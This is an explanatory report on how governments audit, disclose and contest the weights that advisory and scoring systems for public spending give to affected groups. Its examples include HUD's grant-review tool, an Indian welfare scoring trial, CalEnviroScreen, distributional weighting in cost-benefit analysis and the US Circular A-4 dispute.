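# Governing AI systems that advise on public spending: auditing, disclosing and contesting how they weigh the people affected

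## What these systems recommend and why they always weigh people

Governments use software to help decide who gets public money and public services. These advisory systems recommend an allocation, and an official or body then approves, changes or rejects the recommendation. Some use machine learning, in which a model finds patterns in past records. Others apply a formula simple enough for a spreadsheet. Advisory systems are used to recommend which grants to fund, which households to count as poor, and which neighbourhoods should get money for cleaner air or flood defences.

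Budgets are limited, so advice that favours some people usually works against others. An affected group is a set of people who share a trait, such as income, place, disability, ethnicity or age, and who gain or lose together from an allocation. Any method of choosing between affected groups gives each group's gains a weight relative to the others'. Sometimes a legislature has debated these weights and written them down, but often nobody has, and they result from a programmer's choice of data or from the score at which the system starts to recommend support.

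### Tools that screen grants and budget lines

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) pays roughly $77 billion a year to grantees, including local housing authorities. In July 2026 Irving Dennis, its acting chief financial officer, told a Senate committee that HUD does not know how they spend it. FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (2026) reports that Dennis wants AI to gather the invoice or contract behind every cheque a grantee writes to a vendor, to help HUD find waste, fraud and abuse. The tool appears to be part of a larger portal, the HUD Unified Grant System, for which HUD gave the data company Palantir a $500,000 contract. Grantees would have to submit itemised invoices with vendors' names, proof of payment, and signed contracts, according to Housing Online's summary of a notice HUD issued in July.

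*HUD is Planning on Hobbling Federal Financial Assistance for Housing* (Hanes, 2026), a hostile but detailed newsletter article, quotes HUD's request to vendors for machine learning and AI to detect potential fraud. Hanes infers that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, will do the reading, but the quoted passages don't name a particular technology.

This tool checks spending after HUD has made the award rather than ranking applications, and HUD uses its output to decide where to investigate. But only some grantees are investigated, and investigations cost money. HUD estimates that the new reporting will cost $8,834,400 a year across about 30,000 grantees, or about $295 each, which Hanes thinks is far too low. Whatever the true figure, it will burden a grantee with two staff more than a city housing authority. FedScoop also reports that housing and technology experts worry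 that small grantees cannot afford to dispute the tool's mistakes.

The number of mistakes depends partly on the threshold, the score above which a system recommends support, denial or investigation. A lower threshold for investigation catches more fraud, but more grantees who have done nothing wrong then have to answer questions. Hanes could not establish how HUD would handle these false alarms.

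There is little evidence so far that the tool works. Dennis called the pilot a "great success", but it covered ten grantees by Dennis's count and nine by Hanes's, and HUD had not published the results as of July. Dennis aimed to launch the tool on 30 September. A month after that date, HUD published a further notice on its proposal to collect the documents, according to PHADA, an association of public housing directors (*HUD Publishes Notice of Proposed Information Collection for the HUGS Recipient Portal*). HUD issued its first guidance to grantees on 18 November, according to NAHRO (2026), an association of housing officials.

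*Grants Management*, a December 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, describes how two agencies in the US Department of Health and Human Services used an AI tool to screen grant awards and applications. The tool looked for concepts that appear in presidential orders, such as "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and the department's leaders then decided which awards to modify or terminate. Under such a screen, two projects that serve the same people equally well can fare differently because of the words in their applications.

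The same department also reviews grant payments through a separate system. GAO does not describe that system as AI, but it gives some idea of what HUD's grantees might expect. Reviewed payments took a median of two days to process at one agency and three at the other, compared with one day for payments that were not reviewed. Long delays increased more sharply, with the number of payments that took more than a week at one agency rising from 578 in 2024 to 7,052 in 2025.

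### Tools that score eligibility or need

In September 2026 the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur announced the results of a trial of its "Family Score" with the government of Andhra Pradesh, a state of about 17.2 million households. According to Webindia123's *IIT Kanpurs AI-powered family score could redefine how governments identify welfare needs* (2026), which carries the institute's release, machine-learning models use about 15 government datasets to sort each family into a socio-economic category, with no new survey. A similar, older method is the proxy means test, which judges eligibility for social protection from household characteristics that serve as proxies (Amnesty International, 2024).

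The developers calibrated the models against scores from a statewide survey. The survey score is therefore the system's target variable, the measurable quantity that a system predicts or maximises as a proxy for the policy's goal. If the survey undercounted some kind of hardship, such as debt, the models will probably undercount it too. The release states that the models "outperform conventional surveys", but this is hard to assess because the release gives no error rate and the only benchmark it mentions is itself a survey.

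The datasets cover about 13.5 million of the state's households, which is 78% (the release rounds to 75%). The remaining 3.7 million have no score, so officials must decide how to treat them without the model. They could send surveyors to these households, or they could take a missing score as a sign of no need, in which case families that rarely appear in government records would lose out. The institute plans a second phase that extends the score across the state and includes a large validation exercise.

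Nitin Saxena, a dean at the institute, argues in the release that officials remain "fully in control" because the system explains each score it gives. Experience elsewhere in India gives some reason to doubt this. *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*, by The Reporters' Collective, reports that officials in several states said they simply reject anyone the algorithm classes as rich. In Haryana, a government database wrongly listed thousands of people as dead. One of them, a 102-year-old man who had lost his pension, staged a wedding procession in 2022 to prove he was alive. These were different systems, so their errors are not evidence about the accuracy of the Family Score. But the cases do bear on Saxena's claim, because an official who believes that applicants hide their wealth has little reason to overrule the software.

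Scoring may also change what officials mean by poverty. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* summarises Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi's case study of Peru's household targeting system. They argue that when a government turns poverty into data, and the data into categories, it changes its view of who deserves support.

### Tools that direct climate money to places

California's CalEnviroScreen is a long-running example. It scores each census tract, an area of a few thousand people, by multiplying a score for pollution by a score for the residents' vulnerability, which includes factors such as poverty and asthma. The state designates mainly the top-scoring quarter of tracts as disadvantaged communities, and a 2016 law reserves at least a quarter of spending from the state's carbon-market fund for projects in those communities.

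CalEnviroScreen weighs people even though it uses a fixed formula and no machine learning. It multiplies a census tract's pollution score by its vulnerability score, each out of 10, so a tract with 9 for pollution and 4 for vulnerability ties with a tract that has 6 for both. If the designers had added the scores instead, the first tract would have ranked higher. A poor household in a well-off tract gets the tract's score, so it has no claim on the share of spending reserved for high-scoring tracts.

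### Welfare weights, and three ways to treat people equally

A welfare weight is how much one unit of benefit to a person or group counts, relative to the same unit for others. If a dollar for a poor household counts twice as much as a dollar for a rich one, their weights are 2 and 1. Call the benefit to the first group b₁ and its weight w₁, and so on for the other groups. The value of an option is then

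w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + w₃b₃ + …

and the system recommends the option with the highest total. Only the ratios between the weights matter: doubling all of them changes no ranking.

A stated weight is a welfare weight that someone with the authority to set it has written down and adopted. An implicit weight is one that nobody stated but that would explain the system's recommendations, given how much each group benefits. An analyst can work out implicit weights even for software that contains no such numbers, such as a tool that searches applications for phrases.

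An agency that treats everyone equally must still decide how to weigh people, because "equally" has several meanings. Suppose a town can afford only one of three flood-defence projects, which all cost the same.

| Project | People protected | Damage avoided | Days out of home avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside | 100 | $1,000,000 | 500 |
| Millfield | 400 | $800,000 | 1,200 |
| Eastbank | 200 | $500,000 | 4,000 |

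Three rules that can all fairly be called "equal" lead to different recommendations. A system that counts every dollar of damage equally recommends Riverside, where the houses are expensive. One that counts every person equally recommends Millfield, and one that counts every day out of home equally recommends Eastbank, whose residents have nowhere else to go and stay away longest.

The rules give different weights to a dollar of avoided damage in each district, with Riverside's weight set at 1. Counting dollars equally gives all three districts a weight of 1. Counting persons equally gives Millfield a weight of 5, because the project saves $10,000 for each Riverside resident and $2,000 for each Millfield resident, and it gives Eastbank a weight of 4. Counting days equally gives Millfield a weight of 3 and Eastbank 16. Drawing lots among the districts would not avoid weighing people either,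 since it treats the districts equally however many people live in each.

An economist might defend the dollar count by arguing that Riverside's residents gain enough to compensate whichever district would otherwise have had the project. That is a good argument where the compensation really happens, but it still supports one particular set of weights, which someone with authority has to accept.

The example also shows how an implicit weight can be inferred from a choice. Suppose the system recommended Eastbank over Riverside without explanation. Eastbank's avoided damage is half of Riverside's, so a dollar there must count at least twice as much. A single choice gives only this lower limit. An analyst who measured benefit in days would find that the same recommendation needs no special weight, so an implicit weight means little unless we know how the analyst measured the benefits.

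### Who acts at each step

The legislature sets the purpose and the budget, and it can state weights in law, as California's did in a rough way when it reserved money for certain places. The agency turns the purpose into a target variable, picks the data and sets the threshold. A vendor, such as a company or a university, builds the system and decides whatever the contract left open, such as how to treat a household with missing records. The official approves, changes or rejects each recommendation. A reviewer outside the team that runs the system, such as an audit office or a tribunal, examines the system or its results. The recipient, a household or a grantee, supplies much of the data and is affected by the decision.

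A weight can enter at any of these points, and the people it affects may be the last to learn of it. For the HUD tool, Dennis secured funding from congressional appropriators and backing from the White House, and worked with a software company on the technology. When FedScoop contacted dozens of housing organisations and think tanks shortly before the planned launch, none knew the tool existed.

### Two practices to draw on

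An algorithmic impact assessment examines a system's likely effects on people, and an agency completes it before using the system and updates it afterwards. Officials typically answer set questions about the system's purpose, its data and the people it affects, and the agency faces stricter requirements if the answers indicate higher risk, as under the directive that Canada's federal government adopted in 2019. The practice suits advisory systems well because its designers had software in mind and because it takes place before anyone has lost a benefit. However, its questions mostly concern risk, so an agency can answer them in full without stating how much one group's gain counts against another's.

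Cost-benefit analysis comes closer to that question because it compares options by the monetary value of their gains and losses to everyone affected. In regulatory review, a separate body checks an agency's analysis before the agency issues a rule. A White House office has done this in the United States since 1981. Putting gains and losses on one scale makes a doubtful assumption easier to spot, and the reviewer has no stake in the agency's preferred answer, or at least a different one. But this practice developed around regulations, so the reviewer may never see a model that scores grant applications. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis also adds up dollars regardless of who receives them, which in the flood example means choosing Riverside.

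### Audit, disclosure and contestability

In an audit, someone who did not build the system examines its design, outputs or effects to find out what it does to each affected group. An auditor of the Family Score might visit a sample of households and compare their circumstances with their categories, looking especially at families with little information on record.

Disclosure means telling people outside the agency that the system exists, what it predicts, which weights the agency adopted and what the auditors found. HUD publishes an inventory of its uses of AI. In September, FedScoop found no entry in it that matched the grant-spending tool, although a source at the agency said an update was under way.

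Contestability is the practical ability of affected people to challenge a recommendation, or the rule behind it, and have it changed. The pensioner in Haryana needed someone to correct a false record. A family whose Family Score is accurate but falls just outside the category for support has no false record to correct. It would have to challenge the target variable, the threshold or the weights, which is harder. Such challenges also matter for people in Australia whose disability budgets are calculated by computer.

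## Choosing and stating the weights: what cost-benefit analysis offers

People can challenge a weight more easily once someone has written it down, and cost-benefit analysis has a standard formula for doing that. The result is a distributional weight, a stated weight that usually rises as income falls:

w = (reference income / income)^η

The reference income is usually the national median, so a household with that income has a weight of 1. The income elasticity, η, sets how fast the weight falls as income rises. If η is 0, a dollar counts the same for everyone, as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A household with half the reference income has a weight of 2 if η is 1, and 4 if η is 2.

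Economists justify the formula by the diminishing marginal utility of income, the idea that an extra dollar does less good for richer people. A household on $20,000 a year might spend an extra $1,000 on overdue rent, while one on $120,000 might hardly notice it.

### Two flood schemes

Suppose an agency can afford only one of two equally expensive flood schemes. The first prevents $10 million of damage to households with incomes of $120,000, and the second prevents $3 million of damage to households with incomes of $20,000. The reference income is $60,000.

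| η | Weight at $120,000 | Weight at $20,000 | First scheme, weighted | Second scheme, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $10.0m | $3.0m |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.73 | $7.1m | $5.2m |
| 0.67 | 0.63 | 2.09 | $6.3m | $6.3m |
| 1.4 | 0.38 | 4.66 | $3.8m | $14.0m |
| 2 | 0.25 | 9 | $2.5m | $27.0m |

The first scheme wins easily without weights and loses just as easily at η = 1.4. The ranking changes at about η = 0.67. This is the switching value, the value of an assumption at which the recommended option changes. Setting the two totals equal gives 10 × 0.5^η = 3 × 3^η, which simplifies to 6^η = 10/3, where 6 is the ratio between the two incomes. The reference income cancels out, so an agency cannot change this ranking by picking a different one.

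HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, tells analysts to calculate switching values for at least the preferred option. These values can show when officials don't need to settle a disagreement. Officials who disagree about whether η should be 1 or 2 can still agree on the second scheme, because both numbers are above the switching value of 0.67. But if the second scheme saved only $1 million, the ranking would switch at about 1.29, which is between 1 and 2, so the officials would have to settle their disagreement.

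### What value to give η

The best-known American value, 1.4, comes from the 2023 version of Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guidance to federal agencies on analysing regulations. HM Treasury uses 1.3, based on a review of international evidence. Acland (2025), in *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*, gives a range of 1.2 to 2.0 from a recent meta-analysis. Economists estimate such values from choices that move money between better and worse times, such as how much insurance people buy and how much they save.

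Those choices show how much a dollar matters to the same person in different circumstances. To turn them into weights, an analyst has to assume that a dollar does about as much good for one person on $20,000 as for another. Viscusi, in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, accepts that extra income generally does less for a person who grows richer, but argues that the evidence for comparisons between people is much less clear. This is a good reason not to treat 1.4 as a measurement, but a weaker reason to choose 0, which also compares people by assuming that a dollar is worth the same to a poor household as to a rich one.

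η can also express a value judgement. Acland and Greenberg, in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, separate "utility weights", which only correct for the different worth of a dollar, from weights that give disadvantaged people extra priority. An agency that adopts a high η should explain which of these it has in mind, because evidence about insurance can support the first but not the second. OECD's *Distribution and cost-benefit analysis* concludes that there is no easy answer to what the weights should be.

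Anyone adopting a value of η should also work out what it implies. At η = 1.4, a dollar saved for the poorer households in the flood example counts as much as $12.29 saved for the richer ones. The second scheme would therefore win even if it saved only $820,000. Some people who favor weights will think that goes too far, and they should choose a lower η.

### What the money values already contain

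As in Riverside, the damage the first scheme would prevent is high partly because the houses are expensive. If each scheme protects 100 homes from the same depth of water, average damage is $100,000 in the richer district and $30,000 in the poorer one. A system that adds up dollars, or a model trained to predict repair bills, would therefore give each richer household 3.3 times the weight of a poorer one.

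The problem is not limited to floods. HM Treasury tells analysts to start from market prices. For goods without a price, analysts often estimate what people would pay, which is limited by what they can afford. Acland therefore describes distributional weights as removing a bias towards richer people rather than favouring poorer ones.

That argument fails where the money value is the same for everyone. When US agencies estimate the benefit of preventing deaths, they normally use a single value of a statistical life, a figure derived from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. Poorer people would pay less, so using the average already values their safety at more than they would pay for it. Viscusi reports that the average is 1.9 times the income-specific value for a worker at the 10th income percentile, and 1.4 times the value for one at the 25th. Multiplying these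 benefits by a distributional weight would correct for low income twice.

So an agency can't apply one set of weights to everything a system counts. For each benefit, it needs to record whether the money value rises with the recipient's income. The value of avoided repair bills does, but the value of avoided deaths doesn't if the agency uses a national average, and neither does the value of avoided days out of home if it treats every day the same.

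### Whose income, and in what groups

An analyst must make several choices before using the formula, and some of them can change the result as much as η does.

One choice is how to measure income. Acland argues for income after taxes and benefits, because weights based on gross income are too high for poor households and too low for rich ones. Household size matters too, since a family of five on $40,000 is worse off than a single person on the same income. The usual correction is equivalisation, which adjusts a household's income for the number of people who live on it. HM Treasury tells analysts to do this before they apply weights. Without it, groups with large households get weights that are too low. For example, in census data that Acland analysed, people who identify as Hispanic live in households with 0.85 more members, on average, than other Americans.

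Many agencies have only grouped data, such as the number of households with incomes between $20,000 and $60,000. The simplest method is to calculate the weight at the middle of the group. At η = 1.4, with a reference income of $60,000, that gives 1.76. But weights rise steeply at low incomes, so if households are spread evenly across the group, their average weight is 2.07. Acland suggests averaging the weights at the two ends, then averaging the result with the weight in the middle. This gives 2.30, which is closer but too high. An agency with records for each household can avoid the problem by calculating a weight for each one.

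Using household records creates a different problem, because a household's weight grows without limit as its income approaches zero. *Distributional Weights in Economic Analysis* (Hahn and Muller, 2023) applied weights to a proposed US limit on fine-particle air pollution and found that 66% of the net benefits went to the poorest 0.01% of households, which it calls the "dictator paradox". Grouping the households differently could change the size of the net benefits and, in some versions of the analysis, whether they were positive.

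The paradox is a particular risk for software that reads incomes from government databases. Someone with a recorded income near zero may be destitute, or may be a student with wealthy parents or a worker whose payslips are missing. With the weights in the flood example, a household with a recorded income of $600 a year would have a weight of 631, and a few such records could decide which district gets a flood wall.

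Agencies can limit this by capping the weights. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, according to Hahn and Muller, treats every household below the 5th percentile as if it were at the 5th percentile. Acland caps weights at 5 and 0.2, a range that leaves about 85% of US households unaffected. Under both caps, once a household reaches the limit for the poorest, becoming poorer no longer raises its weight. Acland admits that the limits are arbitrary and mainly wants analysts to agree on them so that readers can compare results.

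Weights also have to apply to costs. If the agency paid for its flood scheme with a flat charge of $100 per household, that charge would count as $466 for a household on $20,000 and $38 for one on $120,000. Legal Planet's *Equity Weighting* (2022) notes that when rich and poor pay the same amount, a policy is likely to be a bad deal for the poor unless they gain more than it costs them. A system that weights only the benefits will hide that potential loss. In Hahn and Muller's air-pollution example, weighting only the benefits made the policy look better than weighting both costs and benefits did.

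### Weights between countries and generations

Climate spending raises the same question on a larger scale. Governments use the social cost of carbon, the money value of the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, to decide how much it is worth paying to cut emissions. Much of that damage will fall on poor countries, where the dollar value of lost crops and homes is low. Equity weighting applies the formula to each country's damage. At η = 1.4, a dollar lost in a country with a tenth of the reference income counts as about $25. *Equity weighting increases the social cost of carbon* (Prest and colleagues, 2024) found that applying the American guidance this way would raise the estimate substantially.

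The choice of reference income matters a great deal for carbon, unlike for the flood schemes, because analysts compare the result with the cost of cutting emissions in ordinary dollars. Replacing the world's average income with a national average five times as high makes the carbon figure about 9.5 times as large. Either choice is valid, but the costs of cutting emissions must be weighted against the same reference income. A published carbon cost is hard to interpret if it doesn't state the reference income.

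Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, publishes equity-weighted figures. For emissions in 2024 it recommended €300 a tonne, or €880 for analysts who weight the welfare of present and future generations equally. The lower figure reduces the weight of future welfare by 1% a year simply because it comes later.

Any discount rate is a weight of this kind. HM Treasury discounts most benefits by 3.5% a year for the first 30 years, so £1 of flood damage avoided in year 30 counts as 36p. For effects on life and health the rate is 1.5%, so £1 of health benefit in year 30 counts as 64p. The Treasury uses a lower rate for life and health because people will probably be richer in future and get less from an extra pound, but will value an extra year of life as much as we do.

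This reasoning also relies on diminishing marginal utility. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets the elasticity at 1.0 for comparisons over time, whereas the figure for comparisons between people today is 1.3. An agency whose software follows both documents therefore has two values of η to disclose. For a flood wall that lasts 80 years, the discount rate may affect the ranking more than either value.

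### England's published rates for flood grants

England used published weights for flood spending for well over a decade. Under a policy introduced in 2011, the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) set the grant for a flood scheme partly by how much damage to homes the scheme would prevent. For each £1 of damage avoided, a scheme received 45p in the most deprived fifth of areas, 30p in the next fifth and 20p everywhere else.

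These rates amount to weights of 2.25, 1.5 and 1, which are modest by the formula's standards. At the Treasury's η of 1.3, a weight of 2.25 corresponds to an income slightly more than half of the reference income. The rates' great advantage was that a council could look up its rate, calculate its grant and dispute the result. But they applied to areas rather than households, so a poor family in a prosperous neighbourhood counted at the 20p rate. California's scoring of census tracts would treat such a family in much the same way.

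Defra replaced the system in April 2026. It now pays the first £3 million of a scheme's cost in full and 90% of the rest, and it reserves a minimum share of its investment for deprived communities. The new rules are simpler and require less from councils that struggle to raise their own contribution. However, the minimum share only fixes a total and doesn't show how much more a pound of damage counts in a poor area when two schemes compete. That has to be inferred from the schemes Defra chooses.

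### The dispute over Circular A-4

In the United States, the argument about weights has centred on Circular A-4. Under the 2003 version, agencies are supposed to describe who gains and who loses, but, as Adler's *Benefit–Cost Analysis and Distributional Weights* notes, the circular does not mention weights. *Guidance Is Not Enough* (Robinson, 2025) lists distributional analysis among several requirements that agencies often ignore, perhaps because they lack data or staff, or fear undermining a policy that the administration wants.

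The 2023 version of Circular A-4 allowed agencies to use weights and recommended an η of 1.4. Agencies still had to publish an unweighted estimate, and they were not to treat the weighted one as primary if it was less informative (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). Few agencies had time to try weighting. While at the Food and Drug Administration in 2024, Acland worked on the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

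OMB had asked nine outside experts to review the draft. Blomquist (2025), in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, reports that all but one wanted the conventional, unweighted estimate to remain primary. Blomquist was one of the nine and chose the quotations, but they support the count. William Pizer thought it premature to emphasise weights, and Scott Farrow found that the draft did not adequately support the figure of 1.4. Joseph Aldy worried that a weighted total would be a "black box" from which nobody could tell whether the poorest tenth of households gained overall.

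Economists also object that the winners could compensate the losers, which was the argument for choosing Riverside. The government could build the first flood scheme, tax the richer households $4 million and give the money to the poorer ones, who would then gain more than the $3 million the second scheme offers them. On this view, agencies should choose the projects with the largest total gains and leave redistribution to taxes and benefits.

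That works only if the compensation is paid. Zachary Liscow, a law professor, argues in slides for the NBER, a US network of economists, that there is little evidence that it usually is. Liscow found, for instance, that when state courts ordered more funding for schools in poor areas, the groups who lost out received no offsetting benefits later. An agency that runs a flood programme typically has no power to tax one district and pay another, so it has to choose between the two schemes without assuming that anyone will be compensated.

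Several reviewers took a middle position. Joseph Cordes wanted agencies to show gains and losses by group, separately from the overall total, as analysts of tax policy do. Kenneth Gillingham would have allowed a weighted estimate alongside the standard one. Christina Romer, whose review Blomquist counts as the exception, wanted costs and benefits shown by income group before any weights were applied, so that readers could see what the analyst had assumed. Even Viscusi, who wanted to delete the section on weights, proposed standard income categories so that readers could compare the effects of different agencies' rules.

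The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both want figures for each group and an unweighted total, and they differ mainly over whether to show a weighted total too, and how prominently. In Britain, HM Treasury requires analysts to present weighted estimates next to unweighted ones, which is a reasonable compromise.

But the middle position suits a report on one regulation better than software that ranks 4,000 grant applications. An official can read one table of gains and losses and form a judgement, but nobody will read 4,000 tables, and the software still needs a measure to rank by. An agency could run the ranking with and without weights, and ask officials to look closely at the applications that would receive money in only one of the two rankings.

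The Treasury also warns analysts not to reject a proposal merely because its ratio of benefits to costs falls below a set number, and not to use such ratios to compare proposals with different objectives. Ranking software is prone to both mistakes. Good weights would not make either practice safe, because the ratios would still leave out benefits that nobody could price.

### The guidance now in force

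In January 2025 an executive order (White House, 2025) directed the head of OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 version, which OMB did in February. Viscusi thinks that any Republican administration would have done the same, because the 2023 changes made it easier for regulations to pass, and that a centrist Democratic one probably would have too, because of the weights.

The revocation also changed the weight given to future generations. The 2023 circular used a discount rate of 2%, at which $1 of benefit in 30 years counts as 55 cents today. The 2003 circular uses rates of 3% and 7%, at which the same $1 counts as 41 cents and 13 cents.

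Circular A-4 covers regulations, but most advisory systems recommend spending. Federal spending falls under Circular A-94, which OMB also revised in 2023. The revised A-94 resembled the new A-4 and often referred to it, yet Robinson noted in 2025 that OMB had not rescinded the revised A-94. A-94 is still in use, since OMB's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) updated one of its appendices in March. American agencies therefore have spending guidance that was written to match a regulatory circular the government has withdrawn. An agency that wants to use weights should write down its own reasons for them rather than rely on citing either circular.

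### Why unweighted analysis fails for benefits

The reinstated guidance is least useful for systems that decide who receives a benefit. Conventional cost-benefit analysis treats a payment from taxpayers to a poor family as a transfer, in which one side's loss cancels the other's gain. Leiserson (2026), in *Reforming regulation*, points out that this leaves the whole purpose of benefit programmes out of the analysis. The analysis then counts mostly administrative and paperwork costs, so a rule that expands a benefit will usually appear to do more harm than good.

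Leiserson gives an example from tax. In 2024 the US Treasury announced measures against a form of tax avoidance by large partnerships, which it expected to raise more than $100 billion over ten years. When the next administration moved to reverse part of them, the only economic effect it found was a $163 million saving in compliance costs. Roughly half of the rules that the White House reviewed between 2002 and 2023 were about taxes and transfers.

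With weights, the two sides of a transfer no longer cancel. At η = 1.4, moving $1 from a household on $120,000 to one on $20,000 takes away 0.38 and adds 4.66, a net gain of 4.28. The choice of η then largely determines how much administrative cost a benefit can justify. Leiserson instead proposes exempting these rules from the requirement and letting agencies choose a more suitable analysis. That would remove a misleading number, but an agency that scores families for support would still have to decide how much more a dollar is worth to one family than to another.

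### Who may choose

Cordes argued that weighing gains to different groups is subjective and best left to decision-makers and the political process. Viscusi and Susan Dudley, a former head of the White House office that reviews regulations, argued similarly in the Wall Street Journal that career staff should present the evidence and leave value judgements to politically accountable officials. Their principle seems right, but it applies to unweighted analysis too. A vendor whose system adds up dollars without weighting them has set η to 0, and an accountable official should have to approve that value just as they would have to approve 1.4.

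It is less clear what the public would want those officials to choose. LPE Project's *Equity in Regulatory Cost-Benefit Analysis* suggests that Americans might object to explicit weights because of strong norms of formal equality, or might barely notice them. It was written without knowledge of any direct evidence on the question.

*Popular support for balancing equity and efficiency in resource allocation* (Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues, 2023) offers some indirect evidence from a survey about food benefits. GetCalFresh, an online service that helps Californians apply for food assistance, advertises to find applicants. Adverts in Spanish cost more per enrolment, so when the service aimed for the most enrolments per dollar, it signed up disproportionately few Spanish speakers. The researchers explained this trade-off to 1,532 Americans and asked how they would balance total enrolment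 against the enrolment of Spanish speakers. Respondents generally preferred to enrol fewer people in total so that more Spanish speakers could enrol.

The result suggests that many people will accept a less efficient programme if it reaches a group that would otherwise miss out. It doesn't supply a value of η, because the respondents compared language groups rather than incomes. They might also answer differently about flood walls or a programme they pay for themselves. An agency could run a similar survey on its own programme before it sets the weights. The results would inform the minister or legislature that adopts the weights, but they would not give the weights legal authority.

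The officials who choose the weights may also change their minds or lose an election. An American agency that had built the 2023 circular's weights into its software would have had to reconsider them fifteen months later. Changing the weights is easy if η is a setting that officials can see and alter. If the agency had instead trained a model on past decisions made with those weights, the old weights would continue to shape the model's recommendations after the policy changed.

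## Finding the weights nobody wrote down

Most advisory systems have no setting for η. Their weights come from ordinary design decisions: what the system predicts, which records it learns from, how it combines measurements, and where it sets the threshold. Penalties and caps imposed from outside the system can add more. Anyone who goes through a design in that order can find many of these weights before the system makes any recommendations.

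### What the system predicts

American health systems use commercial software to pick out patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared one widely used product's scores with patients' medical records. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. The software predicted health care costs, which were lower for Black patients than for equally sick White patients because Black patients had less access to care.

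Predicting cost had the same effect as a weight. Suppose a health system spends an average of $7,000 a year on patients in one group and $10,000 on patients in another group with the same illness. A ranking by cost then gives the first group's illness 0.7 times the weight of the second's, so a patient in the first group has to be about 1.4 times as sick to get the same score.

Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, a difference of 288 places in a programme of 1,000. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined predicted costs with predicted health, which reduced the disparity by 84%. This experiment suggests that a builder can fix much of such a problem without collecting new data, though it didn't measure how many hospitals changed what they used.

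The software predicted costs reasonably well, so testing its accuracy would not have exposed the problem. The researchers found it because they had a second measure of need, which included signs of uncontrolled illness. A council could make the same mistake if it used past appointments to predict who needs debt advice, since people who could never get an appointment would appear to have no need.

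### Which records it learns from

A system with a sensible target can still learn from bad measurements of it. In *Predicting social assistance beneficiaries*, Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann (2024) studied this problem in proxy means tests that predict household consumption. They used an earlier survey in Tanzania that had randomly assigned households to report their consumption either in diaries or from memory. They trained one model on each kind of data and ran both on the same households, using diaries as the benchmark.

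The two models were about equally accurate, at 72% for the diary model and 70% for the recall model. But the recall model classed 53% of households as poor, compared with 39% for the diary model, so a fixed budget was split among more households and each payment was smaller.

The recall model also disadvantaged small households. In a large household, the person who answers the survey often doesn't know what everyone else consumed, so the reported total is too low. The model therefore rates large households as poorer than they are. A small household with the same true consumption looks better off and is more likely to be excluded.

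The researchers measured the harm by comparing each model with perfect targeting, giving more weight to money for poorer households, much as distributional weights do. Recall errors accounted for nearly 30% of the recall model's welfare loss. The figure rose to almost half with only the most closely supervised diaries, though just 105 of the test households had kept those. The recall model's extra loss was about 8 percentage points among smaller households and less than 3 among larger ones.

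Old data can cause similar trouble. In Malawi, 61% of households were poor in the harvest season and 69% in the lean season. Models trained on data from the two seasons, a few months apart, disagreed about the eligibility of 16% of smaller households but only 5% of larger ones. The data all came from one 12-month survey, so the study doesn't show how using a five-year-old survey would affect eligibility.

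The Malawi data also give a reason to be wary of vendors who advertise accuracy. A machine-learning model classified 81% of households correctly, and a simple linear model 80%. The machine-learning model still caused the larger welfare loss, mainly because the two models' predictions allowed payments of different sizes.

Even with good records, comparing households requires a common unit. Dividing consumption by the number of people makes a family of four on $8 a day count as equally poor as a single person on $2. Dividing by the square root of household size, which allows for shared housing and cooking, makes the family equivalent to a single person on $4. Either method is defensible, but the first gives large families more priority.

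### How it combines measurements

CalEnviroScreen is a good system to analyze because California publishes every step. The state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) released version 5.0 in July 2026, and since September the state has used it to designate disadvantaged communities.

*CalEnviroScreen 5.0* (August, Bangia and colleagues, 2026) ranks each census tract on 23 indicators and averages the percentiles within four groups. It combines exposures, such as ozone and traffic, with environmental effects, such as nearby waste sites, to get a pollution score. It averages health and socio-economic factors to get a population score, which measures vulnerability. One tract in Parlier, near Fresno, scores 6.88 for pollution and 8.78 for population. The tool multiplies these to get 60.41, which puts the tract in the top 5% of the state.

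The designers openly state that environmental effects count half as much as exposures. They don't state the other weights, which depend on how many indicators are in each group. The first two rows below give shares of the pollution score, and the last two give shares of the population score.

| Group | Indicators in 4.0 | Weight of each | Indicators in 5.0 | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
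| Exposures | 8 | 8.3% | 8 | 8.3% |
| Environmental effects | 5 | 6.7% | 6 | 5.6% |
| Health | 3 | 16.7% | 4 | 12.5% |
| Socio-economic factors | 5 | 10.0% | 5 | 10.0% |

CalEnviroScreen 5.0 added diabetes to the health group, so the weights on asthma, heart disease and low birth weight each fell by a quarter. When people asked for different weights during the consultation, OEHHA's *Responses to Major Comments on the CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Draft* (2026) called this "not feasible" for the new version, even though adding diabetes had changed the weights.

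Such a change can affect some racial groups more than others. In *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool*, Huynh, Chin and colleagues (2023) examined version 4.0 and found that adding health indicators such as cancer would cause tracts with large Black populations to lose their designation, because low birth weight, which disproportionately affects Black infants, would count for less. Whether adding diabetes had the same effect depends on where diabetes is common. OEHHA could check by running version 5.0 without the diabetes indicator.

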